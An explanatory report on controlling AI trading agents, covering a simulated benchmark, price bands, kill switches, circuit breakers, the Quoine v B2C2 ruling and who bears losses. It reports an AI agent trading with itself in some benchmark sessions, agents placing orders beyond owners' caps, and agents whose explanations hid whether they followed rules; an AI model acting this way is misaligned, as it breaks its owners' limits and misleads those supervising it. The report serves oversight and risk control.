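*TradeGauntlet* (November 2026) measured how much limits hinder agents doing legitimate work. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, traded in a simulated market and chose new orders every 60 seconds. In some sessions, they had to buy 40 lots (units of a fixed size) cheaply. In others, they acted as market makers, offering to buy and sell at the same time while holding a position of no more than 30 lots, long or short.

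Every session limited the account's worst-case position. Some sessions added stricter checks that rejected orders much larger than those at the best prices, orders at a third price level on the same side, and orders that would trade against the account's own orders. These checks also capped total open orders on each side.

With these checks on, Sonnet completed about 15% fewer two-sided fills (the number of lots it had both bought and sold). The checks also removed the only misconduct that *TradeGauntlet* detected in these sessions, which was the agent trading with itself. Without the checks or a reminder about conduct, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 market-making sessions. With the checks on, it never did, because the software rejected every such order, so the result doesn't show whether the agent had learned to avoid the problem.

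Of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders, 63 broke the limit on price levels, 16 would have traded with the agent's own orders, and only nine exceeded the cap on total open orders. A firm worried mainly about total exposure might therefore drop the limit on price levels and recover much of the trading lost to rejected orders. *TradeGauntlet* did not test this, and without that limit the agent might have failed the other checks more often.

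A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced Sonnet's sessions with self-trading from 10 of 30 to 2 of 30, with no detectable loss of fills. For Haiku, which seldom traded with itself, the reminder reduced fills by 2.8 lots per session and had no detectable benefit. The effect of an instruction therefore depends on the model, and a firm that switches models should measure that effect again.

In the buying task, neither model triggered an alert, so the checks had no misconduct to prevent. They still reduced the share of the order that Haiku completed by five percentage points.

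The 15% measures completed trades lost in a 12-minute simulation, not lost profit. Whether a check is worth the lost trades depends on the size of the losses it prevents, as in the break-even formula. An owner might reasonably refuse to give up 15% of fills to stop an agent from trading one share with itself, but gladly give them up to stop it from selling an uncovered call.

### Setting limits for volatile markets

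A fixed limit becomes stricter or looser as the market changes. Suppose a share's daily volatility is 1%, and a price band rejects orders more than 3% from the previous day's close. If daily returns follow a normal distribution, the share closes outside the band on about 0.3% of days. If volatility rises to 6%, it closes outside the band on about 62% of days. When the price is outside the band, even orders at the market price are rejected, so an owner who urgently needs to sell may be unable to.

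Widening the band to 18% restores the old frequency, but also lets the agent pay $11,800 for shares that closed at $10,000. A more recent reference price works better. A US trading day has 390 minutes, so a daily volatility of 6% corresponds to about 0.3% a minute. A 3% band around the price a minute ago is ten times that, so it allows almost any genuine order while still catching a mistyped price.

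A price band set around a recent reference price is weak because it follows the market down. If a faulty system's own sales lower the price by 2% a minute, each order can stay within the band while the price falls 18% in ten minutes. This is a good reason for the European Commission to require one band for single orders and another for the total price move over a period. The second band should trigger a pause and a check of the data, since a large fall may be real.

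Order sizes need to shrink in a crash. Under the square-root law, an order's price impact stays the same only if its size changes in proportion to

V / σ²

where V is the day's trading volume and σ is its volatility. On the earlier figures for E-mini futures in the 2010 flash crash, an order would have had to shrink to about 5% of its size, from 75,000 contracts to 3,900, to have the same estimated impact as on the three days before. RTS 6 requires firms to adjust their market and credit risk limits as prices and liquidity alter the impact of their orders.

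Orders to exit a position need a larger cap than orders to enter one. If a $500 cap applied to both during a crash, an owner who had bought $10,000 of shares on a calm day could sell only $500 at a time.

ESMA considers it good practice for firms to measure the impact of their orders during the day and update limits accordingly. However, software might loosen a limit because of volatility the firm itself is causing, so a faulty algorithm's limits would loosen as it did more damage. It is safer to let software tighten limits automatically and require a person to loosen them. Each loosening should also have an end date. Citigroup did not set one when it raised its price threshold in March 2020.

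According to ESMA, firms should record how often each limit blocks an order and test their limits again after a major change in market conditions. A limit that blocks 50 sound orders a day is too tight. A limit that has never blocked anything is harder to judge, because the system may have behaved well or the limit may be too loose. The firm can find out by sending deliberately bad orders through a test copy of the system.

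### Who can stop the system

A pre-trade limit rejects a single order but leaves the system running. If the system keeps sending such orders, a person or an automatic control has to stop it. RTS 6 requires the firm's software to disable a trading system after a set number of repeated executions and keep it disabled until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Monitoring software must also alert staff within five seconds of a problem.

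A mismatch between the broker's record of a position and the agent's is a more reliable trigger for stopping a system than losses are. A system can build a huge position before the price moves against it, and in a thin market one trade at an unusual price can briefly make a healthy account appear to have large losses. A mismatch is an earlier sign of trouble and doesn't depend on the price. Since the two records can differ briefly after any fill, the trigger should allow a few seconds for them to agree.

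The European Commission's RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unfilled orders immediately, and to know which algorithm, trader or client sent each one. A firm can then stop one faulty program without stopping everything else. ESMA adds that a firm should be able to withdraw all or any of its orders with a single decision. RTS 6 also requires compliance staff to have a kill switch or constant contact with someone who does.

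Someone independent of the trader should be able to stop the system, since the trader may hope the position will recover. RTS 6 requires risk managers or another independent team to watch the algorithms alongside the traders. ESMA does not consider the head of the trading desk independent, and says an IT department lacks the powers to challenge a trader. But IT staff may be the first to notice a fault, so they should at least be allowed to stop the system. They also need written instructions on when to do so, which Knight's staff did not have.

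More people should be allowed to stop a system than to restart it, because a mistaken restart can repeat the fault, while a mistaken stop usually leads to some missed trades. For a retail customer, the stop switch should work at the broker, because the computer running the agent may have failed. The agent should not be able to turn its own access back on.

### What to do with the positions left behind

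A kill switch cancels orders but cannot undo trades that have already been executed. RTS 6 requires firms to plan how they will manage the remaining orders and positions and to shut down without disrupting the market. It doesn't specify whether firms should freeze, hedge or close the positions.

Suppose a faulty program has bought $20 million of a share that trades $200 million a day and has a daily volatility of 2%. By the square-root law, with the Tokyo average for Y, selling everything within the day would push the price down by about 0.53%. Even if every share sold at the final price, the cost would be about $107,000. If the firm kept the shares, it would gain or lose $400,000 on a typical one-day move. Selling is the more cautious choice, because the firm pays a modest cost to end a risk it didn't choose to take.

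Hedging with index futures can be quicker than closing the position, because the futures are usually much easier to trade than $20 million of one share. If half of the variance in the share's returns comes from the whole market, selling index futures removes that half and reduces the typical one-day move to about $283,000. But the firm still carries the risk specific to that company and now has two positions to close. If the mandate does not include futures, the hedge is also unauthorised.

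If volatility rises fivefold, the estimated cost of selling and the typical one-day move both rise fivefold, so higher volatility alone does not favour waiting. An emptying order book is a better reason to wait, because the formula then understates the cost of selling. The firm can hedge in a more liquid market and sell the shares gradually as buyers return.

Staff should almost always start by freezing trading briefly while they compare the firm's records with the broker's. Otherwise they could sell too much and end up short, as in the earlier example of a late confirmation. They should then close only the unauthorised part of the position. If the account was meant to hold 100 shares and holds 500, they should sell 400, preferably using limit orders and software other than the program that failed.

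An uncovered option is the exception to a long freeze, because the loss can grow much faster than the share price moves. The owner should buy the missing protective option, or buy back the one sold, as soon as the records confirm the position. The kill switch may also have cancelled stop orders that protected authorised positions, and someone has to restore them.

### Circuit breakers

A firm can use a kill switch to stop its own orders, while a circuit breaker at a trading venue pauses trading for everyone. US stock markets halt for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close and again if it falls 13%, unless the fall comes late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Single shares have separate limits. In Britain, the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires venues to set out how they will manage volatility, and provides for them to cancel trades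 if the mechanism for managing it malfunctions.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 provides some of the best-known evidence in favour of automatic pauses. According to the joint findings of the SEC and CFTC, an automatic pause stopped trading in E-mini futures for five seconds at the bottom of the fall. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The timing suggests that even a short pause can help buyers return, although one event cannot show what would have happened without the pause. The pause covered only the futures, and some individual shares kept falling for several minutes, with a few trading at one cent.

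By contrast, China's trading halts in January 2016 probably added to the selling. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a main share index fell 5% and closed the market for the day after it fell 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule. Investors probably hurried to sell before a halt could trap them, which brought the halt closer. The two thresholds were also so close together that a small further fall after the first pause was enough to close the market. But Chinese shares kept falling that month after the rule was suspended, so the rule was not the only cause of the fall.

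A trading pause gives the owner of an automated system time to check the system's data and positions, but may also prevent the owner from closing those positions. If a share stops trading while related futures continue, a system that holds both can adjust its hedge only by trading the futures. It should therefore recalculate its exposure based on what it can still trade. RTS 6 requires a firm's monitoring to alert staff when one of its algorithms triggers a circuit breaker.

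Circuit breakers respond to prices and do not check whether a trade was authorised. An agent can buy a cryptocurrency it is not allowed to trade, or spend a small account's entire balance on one company's shares, without moving the market. SEC staff consider it critically important to stop erroneous orders before they enter the market, even with circuit breakers in place.

### Kill switches for AI agents

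In February 2026, members of the Bank of England's AI consortium said that AI agents may act too quickly for the usual process, in which staff report a problem and a manager decides whether to use a kill switch. Some worried that a switch could also stop something essential, such as payments. These were the members' own views, not the Bank's policy.

Agents act fast, which is a reason to trigger kill switches automatically, as RTS 6 already requires for repeated executions. The worry about payments is a reason to build switches that can stop one agent or one kind of order. Some members doubted that AI posed a new problem, since algorithms have long traded faster than people can react. Others replied that AI systems can respond differently to the same input and operate at a larger scale. Varying responses make testing harder, because an agent may not behave as it did when the kill switch was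 rehearsed. This matters less if the switch works at the broker, which can refuse every order from the agent however it behaves.

In a June speech, Sarah Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank of England was running simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of agents make them trade alike. Breeden did not propose a rule, but said this work could explore whether markets need safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

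Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, went further in September and called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In November Jonathan Hall of the Financial Policy Committee added collusion between trading agents to the list of risks, according to Jakubowski.

A switch that stops AI agents across a whole market would be harder to build than one that stops a single firm's agents. A firm can trace each order to the program that sent it, but an exchange may have no way to tell whether a retail customer or the customer's agent placed an order. Stopping every agent would also block those trying to reduce risk, and could remove buyers when they are most needed. A switch that blocked only new positions would avoid some of this harm, but its operator would need to know what each account already holds. Brokers have that information and exchanges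 usually do not, so a market-wide stop would probably have to work through brokers.

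## Who bears the loss and who supervises

Courts and exchanges rarely undo unauthorised trades, so the loss usually falls first on the account owner, who then has to find someone to recover it from. If a trade is undone, there may be no loss to divide.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades that programs had made with each other at a price far from the market rate. Quoine ran a crypto exchange and also traded on it, accounting for about 98% of its market-making trades. Quoine's quoting program took prices from other exchanges and used them to post orders. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but overlooked a related change to this program. The program lost its price data and stopped posting orders to trade ether for bitcoin, and the order book emptied over the next six days.

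Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software checked their collateral by calculating what it would cost to close their positions at the prices in the order book. By 19 April so few orders were left that this cost appeared enormous, and the software began forced liquidation, sending market orders to buy ether at the best price on offer.

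The best price came from B2C2, an English trading firm. Its program normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed the program, knew that the order book might one day be empty and that the program needed a starting price to run, so he gave it a default of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate on 19 April was about 0.04 bitcoin.

In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin. At the market rate the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin. The two customers did not have enough bitcoin to pay, so their balances went negative. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

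### Whose knowledge the court examined

Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible", but the exchange relied on a risk statement it had put on its website a month earlier, which reserved a right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The court rejected this argument because Quoine had uploaded the statement without telling users that their contract had changed, and because the clause covered only prices that the exchange's system had got wrong, whereas B2C2's program had quoted the price Boonen gave it.

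Quoine mainly argued that the customers had traded by mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about its terms and the other side actually knew. A court can also set the contract aside if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. Software doesn't know anything in this sense, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. B2C2's program was deterministic (the same inputs always produced the same output), so four of the five judges looked at what its programmer knew.

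The majority considered the whole period from the writing of the code to the trades, so a firm that discovers a counterparty's mistake and leaves its program running to profit from it cannot rely on the programmer's earlier ignorance. The test was whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone acting by mistake would accept the default price, and had set it to take advantage of such a mistake. The majority accepted the trial judge's findings that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and that he thought a trade at that price unlikely.

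They also held that the customers had made no mistake about the terms. The exchange's software had ordered ether for them at the best available price, and they had received it at that price. The customers had wrongly assumed only that the exchange would work properly. The contracts were therefore binding, and Quoine had broken its own terms by cancelling them. The trial judge had refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin because its price had risen so much since the trades, which left B2C2 to claim damages.

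The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have allowed the cancellation. On the morning after the trades, Boonen had e-mailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", which Mance took as proof that B2C2 recognised the error at once. Mance would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen a fundamental error. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". The majority answered that the e-mail came after the trades, and that people who choose to trade through programs give up the chance to review each price before a trade.

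The majority's rule is harsh but easier to apply. B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, so even an overnight delay can complicate a cancellation. Mance's rule is fairer when someone catches an obvious error early and nobody else has relied on the trade. However, it would rarely help the owner of a system that traded without authority. If an agent buys a forbidden share at the normal price, the seller has no reason to suspect a mistake, and the trade would stand under either rule.

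The majority's reasoning also fits a trading agent poorly, because no programmer sets the price that a language model offers. The trial judge expected the law to develop for programs that could be said to have minds of their own. The majority's test also covers the knowledge of the person running the program, so a court would probably look first at what the agent's owner knew.

Mance also asked whether Quoine had authority to sell, on Pulsar's behalf, bitcoin that Pulsar did not own. Neither side argued the point. The customers had accepted forced liquidation as a condition of borrowing, but the judgment does not settle how far such a liquidation can exceed a customer's assets.

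### When a venue cancels a trade

Quoine lost because its contract gave it no power to cancel. Stock exchanges write that power into their rules, usually with a test based on price. Under US rules on clearly erroneous trades, a firm normally has to request a review within 30 minutes, and the exchange compares the trade with a reference price. The outcomes differ widely:

| Event | Size of the price error | What happened to the trades |
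|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | 60% or more from the price shortly before | US venues cancelled more than 20,000 |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 30% or more from the opening price | Cancelled in six stocks |
| Quoine, 2017 | About 250 times the market rate | Exchange cancelled all 13 and lost in court |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Stockholm's main index down 8% at its lowest | Nasdaq cancelled none |

US venues chose the 60% threshold for cancelling trades after the crash. An investor who had sold at 59% below the earlier price got no relief, and nobody could have known during the crash which trades would stand. Thresholds fixed in advance remove that uncertainty, although any threshold leaves some investors just outside it.

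None of these tests depends on whether the owner authorised the trade, and an exchange cannot see what an owner has authorised. Knight's router traded 154 stocks without permission, and in most of those stocks the trades stood because prices had not moved far enough to justify cancelling them.

Cancelling a trade can also harm people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a fund buys 1,000 shares at $8 during a crash and sells them ten minutes later at $19. If the exchange then cancels only the purchase, the fund has sold 1,000 shares it does not own, which leaves it with a short position it did not choose.

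### Who pays when the trade stands

Suppose an owner caps each order at $5,000, but the agent buys $12,000 of a company's shares in one order, and the shares halve in value. The $7,000 above the cap has lost $3,500. The broker takes the loss from the owner's account, and whether the owner can recover it depends largely on why the cap failed.

If the owner had set the cap in the broker's own settings and the broker's software did not apply it, the owner has a good claim against the broker. Interactive Brokers compensated its customers after its software rejected negative oil prices in 2020. If the program connecting the agent to the broker turned a $1,200 order into a $12,000 one, the program's developer is at fault, but many of these programs are free and open-source, with licences that usually exclude liability. If the language model failed to follow a clear instruction, the company that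 supplies the model is most directly responsible for the failure, but its terms usually limit its liability. The owner would also have to show that misreading one sentence was a defect, even though the supplier warns that the model makes mistakes. An owner who mentioned the cap only in a chat therefore has the weakest position.

In August 2026 a Robinhood spokesperson said that "customers are solely responsible for how the agents are built" and for anything the agents do as a result (Adoni, *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, 2026). The company's launch terms in May had already disclaimed responsibility for losses from agents' decisions.

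This rule is reasonable because the customer picks the agent, writes its instructions, decides how much money it gets and can disconnect it. Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instructions with the agent's trades only after the trades happen. When an unauthorised order arrives, it can look just like a strange but genuine one. Sophie Gerber, who runs the regulatory reporting company TRAction, told Adoni that people who give an agent permission are as responsible for its actions as if they had acted themselves. Also, if a broker refunded every loss a customer called unauthorised, customers could keep their winnings and dispute their losses.

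The case against relying on customers to supervise their agents begins with Robinhood's own warnings. The risk disclosure in its *Put institutional power to work* makes customers responsible for monitoring their positions and ensuring that the agent works as intended, but warns that agents' strategies can "be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". A customer at work or asleep cannot watch an agent that trades in seconds, while the broker's software already checks every order. Only the broker can stop orders from reaching the market with a block that the agent cannot remove.

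Christiana Aristidou, a technology lawyer whom Adoni interviewed, expects responsibility to follow capability, control and the power to prevent harm. On that view, a broker would pay for losses from an order it could easily have stopped. Aristidou also points out that an agent might favour products that earn the platform higher commissions. A broker that profits from such orders has a weaker case for making the customer bear all the losses.

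The phrase "how the agents are built" also poorly describes the agents Robinhood announced for its own app in September. The customer chooses a model and gives instructions, while Robinhood supplies the interface, trading tools and memory. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a contract for employees who tested such an agent before its release, nevertheless makes the tester responsible for every trade. Robinhood was still building the setting that required approval of each trade, and testers were responsible for trades made while it was missing or broken. Trades were "final and binding", and switching the agent off did not cancel orders Robinhood had already received. Employees kept any remedies in their ordinary customer agreements, and the terms for the public may differ. It is also easier to defend asking staff to accept a missing safeguard in a voluntary test than asking customers to accept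 one.

Holding the customer solely responsible is reasonable for losses that come from the customer's instructions or choice of agent, but much less so when the broker's own tool is faulty or a limit the broker offered fails. In the example, the customer should bear the $3,500 if the cap existed only in a chat with an outside agent, and the broker should bear it if the cap was a setting in the broker's app.

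Either side would need evidence of what happened, and Aristidou expects that the first question in court may be whether anyone can reconstruct it. That requires records of the customer's original instructions, the data the agent received, the version of the agent that acted, and the broker's warnings and blocks. Customers can keep dated copies of their instructions and every change to them. Without a copy, a customer who says the agent ignored a cap may depend on the broker's records to prove that the cap existed.

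### Regulators' positions on customers' agents

In June 2026 a group of House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman asked the SEC who is responsible for these trades. Foster and Sherman (2026) noted that brokers deny controlling, supervising, monitoring or auditing the agents that customers connect. They asked whether a customer's use of an agent reduces the broker's duties on supervision, record-keeping and best execution. They also asked what liability AI developers have, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser. Registration would matter because an adviser has to act in the client's interest and cannot simply disclaim that duty.

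The letter's deadline for answers was 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), found no public reply by 13 August. The SEC may have answered privately, but customers and brokers cannot rely on an answer they haven't seen.

FINRA has concentrated on how brokers themselves use AI. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) added a section on generative AI. The law firm Snell & Wilmer interpreted this as a significant change, and its *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) argued that a broker's duties to supervise and keep records shift materially once an AI system can act. In January FINRA wrote that its observations on agents created no new requirements and that its existing rules apply whatever the technology. The two views are compatible, since the same duty to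 supervise requires more work when software can trade than when it only drafts emails. Neither settles whether a broker must supervise a customer's agent.

India's markets regulator, SEBI, gave brokers a clearer role in its February 2025 circular on algorithmic trading by retail investors, which treats the broker as the principal and an outside supplier of algorithms as the broker's agent. A broker in India would therefore struggle to argue that the customer alone was responsible for a supplier's faulty program. The circular also requires an identifier on each algorithmic order so that the exchange can trace it. It has separate provisions for customers who write their own programs, but a customer who connects a general-purpose chatbot doesn't clearly fit either these provisions or those for outside suppliers.

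In Britain, the FCA's Mills Review of AI in financial services, published in July 2026, discussed agents that influence consumers' financial choices but did not directly address agents that trade, according to Adoni. In the US, the UK and the EU, the contract between customer and broker therefore still largely determines how losses are divided.

### Supervision inside a trading firm

A retail owner may be the only person supervising an agent. Under RTS 6, a firm that trades by algorithm in Britain or the EU must divide supervision among traders, risk managers and compliance staff. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, did this. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment and supporting documents, requested data, and met the firms.

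All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran these checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. The weaknesses were mostly in supporting work, such as testing and documenting the controls and deciding who was in charge of them.

To supervise its algorithms, a firm first needs an inventory of the ones it is running. At the better firms, each entry described what the algorithm was meant to do, who owned it, who could operate it, which markets it traded and sometimes its risk limits. Some inventories left out who could operate the algorithm. Staff can also find unauthorised trades by comparing the inventory with the day's fills. This would have flagged Hygentra's first position in XRP or litecoin, and the company could have corrected either the engine or the inventory before there were 165 such positions.

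Pre-trade and post-trade controls need named owners, just as algorithms do. The FCA found that some firms had not clearly defined or documented who was responsible for these controls. A limit without an owner tends to stay at its last setting. The owner should have the power to tighten the limit and the duty to review it, and a deputy should cover absences.

A firm should test an algorithm on stressed markets before letting it trade. Some of the ten firms replayed past crises, some invented scenarios, and others did both. The best firms added new crises to their test data soon after they happened, while some others ran tests that were too simple or covered too few kinds of market. Firms need both methods. Replaying history from before April 2020 would never have exposed a program to a negative oil price, although a tester could easily have invented one. Invented scenarios tend to leave out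 the delays and missing data of real crises.

The next step is a pilot with small live trades that staff examine closely. The pilot can expose, at little cost, an order in the wrong instrument, a buy that should have been a sell, or a quantity ten times too large. It is a poor guide to how full-sized orders will affect the market. Under the square-root law, an order one-hundredth of the normal size moves the price a tenth as far, and a pilot on a quiet day does not test the algorithm in a thin order book. Many firms also gave an established algorithm a full new review before it entered another market, which is sensible because a program can depend on features of one market that another lacks.

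Most of the ten firms clearly defined a material change, meaning one large enough to need fresh testing and approval. Some also looked for changes that staff had wrongly treated as minor. The definition should cover settings and installations as well as trading code. At Hygentra, one setting switched off every stop for 13 days, and at Knight the failure began with one server that a technician missed. For a trading agent, a new version of the language model or a rewritten prompt should count as material.

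The FCA found that firms that bought their algorithms relied on the supplier's simulation tests, and that some did not understand well how the supplier had developed the algorithm. A firm that builds an agent on another company's language model is in a similar position, and the supplier is unlikely to have tested the model against the firm's own limits.

*When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), a CFA Institute blog post, reports that a researcher at the hedge fund Two Sigma altered live trading models without adequate oversight for almost four years. The models were trading on settings that nobody had approved, yet each order could look normal on its own. Two Sigma paid $90 million to settle the SEC's case in January 2025 and had already repaid its clients $165 million. The firm bore its clients' losses because it owed them a duty of the kind that brokers try to avoid with disclaimers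 to retail customers.

The post argues that once software starts the trades, the important decision is how to design the system and its limits, so the people who approve them should be accountable. That is right for losses that build up over many trades, none of which breaks a limit, but in sudden failures the people watching the system also have to answer for how quickly they acted.

Sign-off by senior managers makes named people accountable. Some of the ten firms required a senior manager to approve every change to an algorithm, however small. This makes it hard for a trader to make a change unnoticed, but a manager who approves 30 small changes a day may stop reading them, as Citigroup's trader did with pop-up warnings. Firms would do better to reserve senior approval for new algorithms, material changes and higher limits, and have another engineer check the rest. Senior managers also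 need information, and at some firms the board received no reports on which algorithms the firm had deployed.

Compliance staff are supposed to provide an independent check, and RTS 6 requires them to have at least a general understanding of the firm's algorithms. At some firms they knew too little to challenge the traders or did not understand the pre-trade controls, while at others they questioned developers closely before a new algorithm went live. A firm can test this by asking someone in compliance to explain, without a trader's help, what would stop an algorithm that kept buying.

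Finally, a firm needs a written plan for incidents. The plan should name who can stop the system, who tells clients, and whom to call at each broker and venue, because the time limit for requesting a cancellation may be only half an hour. Someone should save the logs, settings and model version before engineers start repairs, since a repair can destroy evidence. Staff should rehearse the plan when key people are on leave, as key people were at Citigroup in May 2022.

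### What a review of ten firms can show

A sample of ten firms can establish that a weakness exists, but not how common it is. The FCA did not describe the sample as random. If a quarter of all such firms had inadequate pre-trade controls, even a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time. The finding that all ten had adequate controls is therefore encouraging, but many other firms could still have inadequate ones.

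The review attributes most weaknesses to "some" firms without saying how many. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, states that the regulator had required attestations (formal confirmations that a firm will make or has made improvements) from two of the ten firms reviewed. The FCA had made no further data requests since completing the review. The CFA Institute's post says the review found persistent weaknesses "across the industry", but a sample of ten firms is too small to support that claim.

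The evidence also came largely from documents and meetings. A control can look adequate on paper but fail in use, as Webull's unused option checks would have. The firms trade professionally with their own money, so the results can't be applied to brokers with retail customers. The review took place before those brokers opened their platforms to trading agents. Its most useful finding is the pattern of strong limits alongside weaker testing and ownership. That pattern is worrying in an abnormal market, when a firm may need to change a limit quickly and has to know who can do it.

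### A regulator and an industry body on AI in trading

Two 2026 publications differ on whether these arrangements are good enough for AI. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body whose members include large banks and investors, thinks they mostly are. The AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, wants clearer standards before trading agents spread.

FMSB's *AI in Trading* (February 2026) draws on discussions with FMSB members, who reported that AI is usually a small part of a larger trading system. For example, it may forecast trading volume for an ordinary execution algorithm to use. Limits on price, order size and position sit outside the AI and apply whatever it produces. FMSB therefore saw no clear need for separate AI rules. It recommended that firms put less effort into explaining how a complex model reaches its decisions and more into monitoring what it does. That advice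 fits the evidence from trading agents, whose explanations did not reliably show whether they had followed their rules.

The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (April 2026) looks at the whole market and up to ten years ahead. Even if every firm controls its own models well, the models may react to the same data in the same way and deepen a crash. The AFM suggests closer scrutiny of opaque or high-risk systems and more predictable, proportionate treatment of well-governed ones. It also wants supervisors to define clear accountability standards before firms deploy AI trading agents at scale.

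The AFM and the FMSB agree that using AI does not reduce anyone's responsibility. The AFM holds market participants fully accountable for their systems, and the FMSB wants clear accountability for the coders, traders and managers behind each one. The three groups on the FMSB's list can each blame the others, so a firm still needs one named owner for each system.

They disagree about new rules partly because they are looking at different things. The FMSB described wholesale markets in early 2026 and wrote that generative AI was not understood to be in direct use for trading there. Three months later, Robinhood let retail customers connect language models to their accounts. Robinhood's move does not contradict the FMSB's account of banks, but the FMSB's confidence in existing controls cannot extend to brokers that let an agent sell uncovered options with no limit enforced outside the model.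 The FMSB's members would also bear the cost of new rules, which gives them a reason to prefer the existing ones.

The AFM's report is exploratory, and much of it worries about markets that do not yet exist. It offers little evidence of how often models already amplify each other's trades. However, its call to settle accountability early does not depend on its predictions, because customers who already have agent accounts need to know before a loss which part of it the broker will bear.
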